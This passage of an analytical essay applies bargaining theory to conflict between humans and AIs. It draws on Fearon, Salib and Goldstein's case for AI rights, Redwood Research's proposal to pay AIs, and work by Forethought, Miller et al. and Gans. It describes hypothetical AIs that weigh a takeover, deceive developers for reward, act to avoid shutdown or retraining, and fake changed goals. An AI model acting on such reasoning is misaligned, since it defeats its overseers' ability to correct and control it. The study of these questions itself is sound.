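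Such a refusal is a side constraint, so the AI never weighs humanity's survival against the value of a galaxy. Its reasons for refusing could be quite alien. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI's motives would not have to match human ones in every possible case, as long as they led to safe behaviour whenever it had a real opportunity to do harm.

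Carlsmith also doubts that AI motives will be as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, whereas human desires could not evolve to target genetic fitness directly because early humans had no concept of it. Training can build on these concepts, though knowing what honesty is doesn't make a model honest. He adds that people who treat each case of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases in which models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

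He admits that his approach has weaknesses. An AI that also had some long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its refusals didn't cover, and strange motives would make it harder for developers to predict where those gaps were. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the refusals of AIs that are smarter than humans and have alien drives. If developers have to do so at all, he thinks they should move to something safer as quickly as possible.

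In late 2025, Carlsmith wrote that he had not yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents the following July is not clearly such a case, since the agents' motives were familiar, but it suggests that an AI can fail to refuse even when its motives are easy for people to understand.

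## Bargaining and fighting over resources

An AI that doesn't care about humans, and has no rule against seizing power, might still prefer a deal to a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries go to war when war destroys things that both sides want. In principle, they could instead agree on a division that reflects each side's chance of winning, and share what fighting would have destroyed.

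Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply this reasoning to humans and AIs. They imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and give each side a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40% of the resources on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40%.

Fearon gave three reasons why rational sides might still fail to agree. They may have private information about their strength and reasons to lie about it. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Or they may want something they can't divide, although Fearon thought this was rarely a full explanation, because one side can usually find a way to compensate the other.

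### Hidden strength and indivisible prizes

Suppose humans and an AI each believe they have a 70% chance of winning. Each side then expects war to be worth 0.7 × 80% = 56% of the resources, and no split can give both of them 56%. They could compare their evidence, but revealing how the AI would win would help humans stop it, and revealing how humans would shut it down would help it survive. A superintelligence might estimate its chances very accurately, but humans would have little reason to believe what it told them. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs partly because secrecy would make it harder for humans to judge what AIs can do.

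Energy, matter, land and computing power are easy to divide. Control is harder to divide, since humans either can switch an AI off or can't. On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would prefer an undivided universe. That preference doesn't make the universe an indivisible prize in Fearon's sense, because half of it would still be worth a great deal to an AI with open-ended goals, even if the whole would be worth more. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions, because such plans are more reliable. This is a better reason to expect it to reject a deal, since any deal that leaves humans free also leaves them making decisions.

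### When power shifts

The most serious obstacle to a deal is that the AI's power may be growing. Suppose humans have an 80% chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance in a year, and that a war at either time destroys 20% of the resources. If humans attack today, they can expect 0.8 × 80% = 64% of the resources from then on. If they wait a year, the AI could expect 72% from a war and would accept no less in a deal, so humans could keep at most 28%. Even if humans had everything during the first year, their average share over ten years would be about 35%, so they do better by attacking now.

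The AI would gain by promising humans 65% forever, because it would keep 35%, while a war today would give it only 16% on average. But once it was stronger, it would have no reason to keep the promise, and humans would know that. Political scientists call this situation the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

Humans have trouble making believable promises too. They can retrain or delete an AI while they are still stronger, and a promise not to do so is easy to break. They might also build a rival AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think this possibility would give a superintelligence a deadline it didn't control, which might push even a young AI to act before it was ready.

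If an AI became so powerful that it was certain to win without destroying anything it wanted, Fearon's puzzle would no longer apply. The AI could get all the resources by fighting, so humans could not offer a split it preferred. Bargaining can protect humans only while fighting might fail or would destroy something the AI wants.

### A game between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein focus on AIs of "moderate" power, which are roughly as capable as humans and could win or lose a conflict with them. Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company can delete or retrain it if it has the wrong goals. They model the conflict as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI is anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing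 their goals. The table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration and say that only their order matters here.

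One possible remedy is to give AIs a right not to be needlessly deleted or reprogrammed. In one version of the game, an AI with this right gets 1,500 for obeying humans who exploit it, more than the 1,000 it would get by attacking them, and the humans get 3,500. But the remedy is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to ignore the AI and get 3,000, if they could count on it not to attack. Humans would also be tempted to take the right away later, because it makes AIs better off only by making humans worse off.

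Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no courts left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one that gives an AI computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 points from a successful attack. Ownership would also give AIs something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter them.

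The argument depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein ignore this in their simple model, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/d points, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, the AI could value next year's trades about 20% less than this year's and still prefer trading. With one trade a month, the limit would be about 0.7% a year. An AI that expected to be replaced soon might discount the future much more steeply.

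Trade also doesn't remove the danger that both sides attack because each expects the other to. Suppose peaceful trade is worth V points to each side in total. Trading is then the better choice only if the chance that the other side will also trade is greater than

1,000 / (V − 4,000).

Each side must be at least 91% confident in the other if V is 5,100, 50% if V is 6,000, and 10% if V is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack remains possible, and argue that legal rights would help by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

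### Whether humans would have anything to sell

Trade can prevent conflict only if humans have something an AI wants and can't get more easily by force. Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true even if AIs were better than humans at every task, because of comparative advantage. They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays a slower accountant $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay humans to look after its computers so that it could use all its computing power to search for primes.

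The AI in this example has a single open-ended goal. There are always more primes to find, so it always has a better use for its computing power than the work it gives to humans, and it keeps trading. An AI with goals it can fully satisfy might run out of reasons to hire anyone, although it would also have less to gain from a war. So for Salib and Goldstein's argument, a narrow optimiser could be a better trading partner than an easily satisfied AI.

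The argument fails if the AI is short of something humans need to live. Growing food for one person takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight if crops capture 1% of it. If an AI could use that sunlight to produce something it valued more than the person's work, it would not pay her enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let humans starve. An AI short of computer chips would be safer, because people don't need chips to survive.

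They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, for example, and most studies of trade between countries link it to peace. But neither side in these cases could copy itself in seconds or learn to do all of the other side's work, so the evidence is more relevant to early AIs of moderate power than to a superintelligence.

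One criticism of giving AIs legal rights is that an AI could use its earnings to become too powerful for humans to resist. Redwood Research warns that such rights would let ambitious AIs outcompete humans economically. In response, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves freely and forbid them to invest in weapons or political influence. They also argue that an AI of moderate power would attack anyway if it had no rights, so granting rights would at worst delay the conflict. This second argument depends on the prisoner's dilemma being the right model. If humans could have controlled the AI for decades without granting it rights, the wealth it gained through those rights might create a new danger.

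### The price of peace

The number of goals an AI has can change how large a share it would accept instead of fighting. In the earlier model of satiable goals, an agent with n goals and R units of resources has a total utility of n(1 − e^(−R/n)). Suppose there are ten units in all, and fighting gives the agent a 50% chance of getting all ten and a 50% chance of getting nothing. It prefers a certain x units to fighting if

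n(1 − e^(−x/n)) > 0.5 × n(1 − e^(−10/n)).

The table shows the smallest share it would accept in this case and in two variations.

| Number of goals | 50% chance of winning | 50% chance, and fighting destroys 20% | 99% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 46% |
| 10 | 38% | 32% | 98% |
| 100 | 49% | 39% | 99% |

An agent with one goal is half satisfied by 0.7 units of a resource, so if ten units are available, the other 9.3 are worth only as much to it as the first 0.7. It has nothing to gain by risking a sure 0.7 units on a coin toss for all ten. An agent with a hundred goals would still be mostly unsatisfied with ten units, so it values the tenth unit almost as much as the first, and a 50% chance of ten units nearly as much as a certain five. A paperclip maximiser that valued every unit equally would demand exactly five units to give up that chance, so an agent with a hundred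 satiable goals bargains much as a paperclip maximiser does.

Suppose fighting would destroy 20% of the resources, and humans would accept no less than the 40% they expect to get by fighting. If the AI has one goal, both sides would accept any deal that gives it between 7% and 60%. If it has a hundred goals, that range shrinks to between 39% and 60%. A deal is still possible, but the two sides have less room to misjudge each other's strength.

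As in the earlier model, the extra goals matter only because they increase the agent's total needs. If each of the hundred goals needed a hundredth as much, the agent would again accept 7%. The last column of the table is more worrying. Even an agent with one easily satisfied goal demands nearly half of everything if it is 99% sure of winning. If it were certain, it would accept nothing less than the whole, although it would care very little about the last few units.

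### Wanting different things

Varied goals can also make a deal more attractive, if they lead the two sides to value different things. Suppose humans and an AI have ten units of farmland and ten of computing power to divide. Each unit of farmland is worth 9 points to humans and each unit of computing power 1 point, and the reverse is true for the AI. If they split both equally, each side gets 50 points. If humans take all the farmland and the AI takes all the computing power, each side gets 90. If they fight a war that destroys 20% of everything, and each has a 50% chance of winning what is left, each side gets only 40 on average.

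Both sides gain from the exchange because they value the resources differently. If the AI valued farmland and computing power in the same proportions as humans do, no exchange could improve on 50 points each. An AI with many wants might be more likely to have some that humans could satisfy with little effort. For example, Salib and Goldstein mention the speculative possibility that AIs trained on human text will prefer humans to do certain tasks, which would give an AI a reason to keep some people alive and willing to work. But an AI with more wants is also more likely to want something that humans need, such as farmland.

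### Paying for modest wants

Redwood Research proposes that developers satisfy an AI's modest wants, a deal they could offer without changing the law. Its example is Alex, an AI in a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Alex wants high reward in training and sometimes deceives its developers to get it. When the developers catch Alex deceiving them, they punish it, so it learns to hide its deception better and eventually seizes control to secure its reward. In Redwood Research's version, the developers promise Alex the highest reward after every task unless they catch it undermining them. They can easily keep this promise by calculating a training update with that reward and not applying it to the model in use.

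To find out how much to pay, developers would offer the AI a choice between a certain payment and a gamble, such as a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent. An AI with only modest wants would then try to take over only if its chance of success was greater than 99% multiplied by its confidence that the developers would keep paying. That threshold would be about 89% if it was 90% confident in them, and just under 50% if it was 50% confident.

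An AI has good reason to doubt its developers, because they control much of what it sees and could train it to hold false beliefs. Redwood Research therefore recommends that developers keep their promises to AIs even in experiments. It may also be difficult to get an AI to reveal what it wants. The post describes two attempts at a version of the procedure with Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity in one attempt and rejected both options in the other.

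The method also has trouble with wants that concern more than one task. If an AI wants developers to store its weights (the numbers that make up the model) permanently, the developers can't test this with repeated offers, because they either store the weights or they don't. An AI might judge a gamble with stated odds sensibly but be overconfident about its own plan for a takeover. Paying an AI regardless of what it does might make it lazy. Developers could train it to work harder, but the training might make it value the payment less.

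Redwood Research does not expect the method to restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. It mainly hopes the method will help with earlier systems that mostly want to help but do sloppy safety research because they are chasing high scores. If these systems were sure of a high score, they might concentrate on the research itself.

### Making an AI cautious about gambles

Developers could also try to train an AI to prefer safe gains to risky ones, as Forethought recommends. Forethought suggests a curve on which wealth w has utility 1 − e^(−αw), which never rises above 1 however much the AI owns. Suppose α is about 0.0082, just large enough for the AI to prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. Because its utility is capped, the same AI would prefer a certain $85 to a 50% chance of owning the whole world, and a certain $565 to a 99% chance of owning it.

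An AI like this would accept very little in exchange for not fighting, but only if its preferences followed the same curve for small and large prizes. People who turn down small gambles usually accept large ones on terms this generous, and an AI that learned caution from small gambles might not be cautious about a takeover. Developers can't safely test this by giving it a real chance to take over the world. The curve also wouldn't deter an AI that sees no risk in a takeover. Even an AI that followed the curve might go to great lengths to avoid losses, like the AI that hated red paperclips.

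### Adopting new goals to win trust

The need to bargain could also change what an AI wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser that has reached human-level intelligence and expects its programmers to turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would realise that it had no reason to keep its promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give their desires the same weight as paperclips, and later adds human flourishing to the function.

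Omohundro suggested in 2008 that an AI might change its utility function to improve its dealings with other agents. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a 20% chance of surviving if it keeps its original goal, and would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if it survived. If it adds goals that involve caring about people, its chance of survival rises to 90%, but it would make only 500 tonnes. Its expected output is 200 tonnes if it keeps its original goal and 450 if it changes, so its desire for paperclips gives it a reason to start caring about people.

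An AI could solve the problem of shifting power by changing its own goals so that it would still want to keep its promise after it became stronger. But others must be able to see that it has really changed, since it might only pretend to change or hide a program that later restores its old goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might prove its sincerity by making its code easier to understand. That would be hard for a neural network, whose goals are not written down. The approach also works only if the AI needs other agents' goodwill. An AI that is already by far the most powerful agent gains nothing by changing its goals for them.

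Agents can also make conflict more likely by changing their own preferences to get a better deal. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them changes itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both make this change, no split can satisfy them and they get nothing.

Miller and colleagues also consider many equally advanced AIs competing so fiercely that any slight disadvantage is fatal. Each gains a little by caring less about its original goal and more about whatever makes others treat it well. Unless they agree to limit these changes, they all end up with almost the same goals, and even the AI that started as a paperclip maximiser barely cares about paperclips. Competition could therefore make an AI's goals more complex at first and then make different AIs' goals more alike. Humans would benefit only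 if the AIs still had something to gain from human goodwill.

### Fear of losing control

A paperclip maximiser might also hold back because the AI it would need to build to seize power could threaten it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an economy in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. A newly built AI has no power and must use resources to gain it. Suppose humans hold 100 units, spread evenly among people whose strength ranges from 0 to 1. An AI that reaches strength s can take 100s units. If reaching that strength uses 40s² units, each increase in strength brings in more than it uses, so the AI takes all 100 units and has 60 left. If it uses 100s² units, the AI stops at a strength of 0.5, takes 50 units and has 25 left.

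Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating specialised AIs, and that it can gain power only by creating one that specialises in gaining power. The new AI would be stronger than the paperclip maximiser and would take all the resources it could, including the maximiser's, to become stronger still. The maximiser would end up with no paperclips, so it would never switch the new AI on. It faces the same problem with its creation as humans face with theirs. It would still create AIs that specialise in research, because they could not take its resources, and it would get everything else it needed through voluntary trade.

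Gans accepts that the result fails if an AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goal. It could also fail if a superintelligence were much better than humans at controlling what it builds. Gans's model also omits the threat of shutdown. An AI that expected humans to delete it tomorrow would make no more paperclips whether or not it created something dangerous, so it would lose little by doing so. Fear of losing control restrains an AI only if it has something to lose, and in Salib and Goldstein's model, AIs have nothing to lose under current law.

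This kind of fear might restrain an AI with complex goals more than a narrow optimiser. A paperclip maximiser could describe its goal to a successor in a few lines of code, although Gans doubts that even this would let it control the successor. An AI with thousands of wants picked up in training that it could not fully describe would find it much harder to build a successor that shared them all. It might therefore delay building a more powerful AI, which would give humans more time to negotiate with it. But this would not help if the AI could copy itself, because its copies would have the same wants even if it couldn't describe them.
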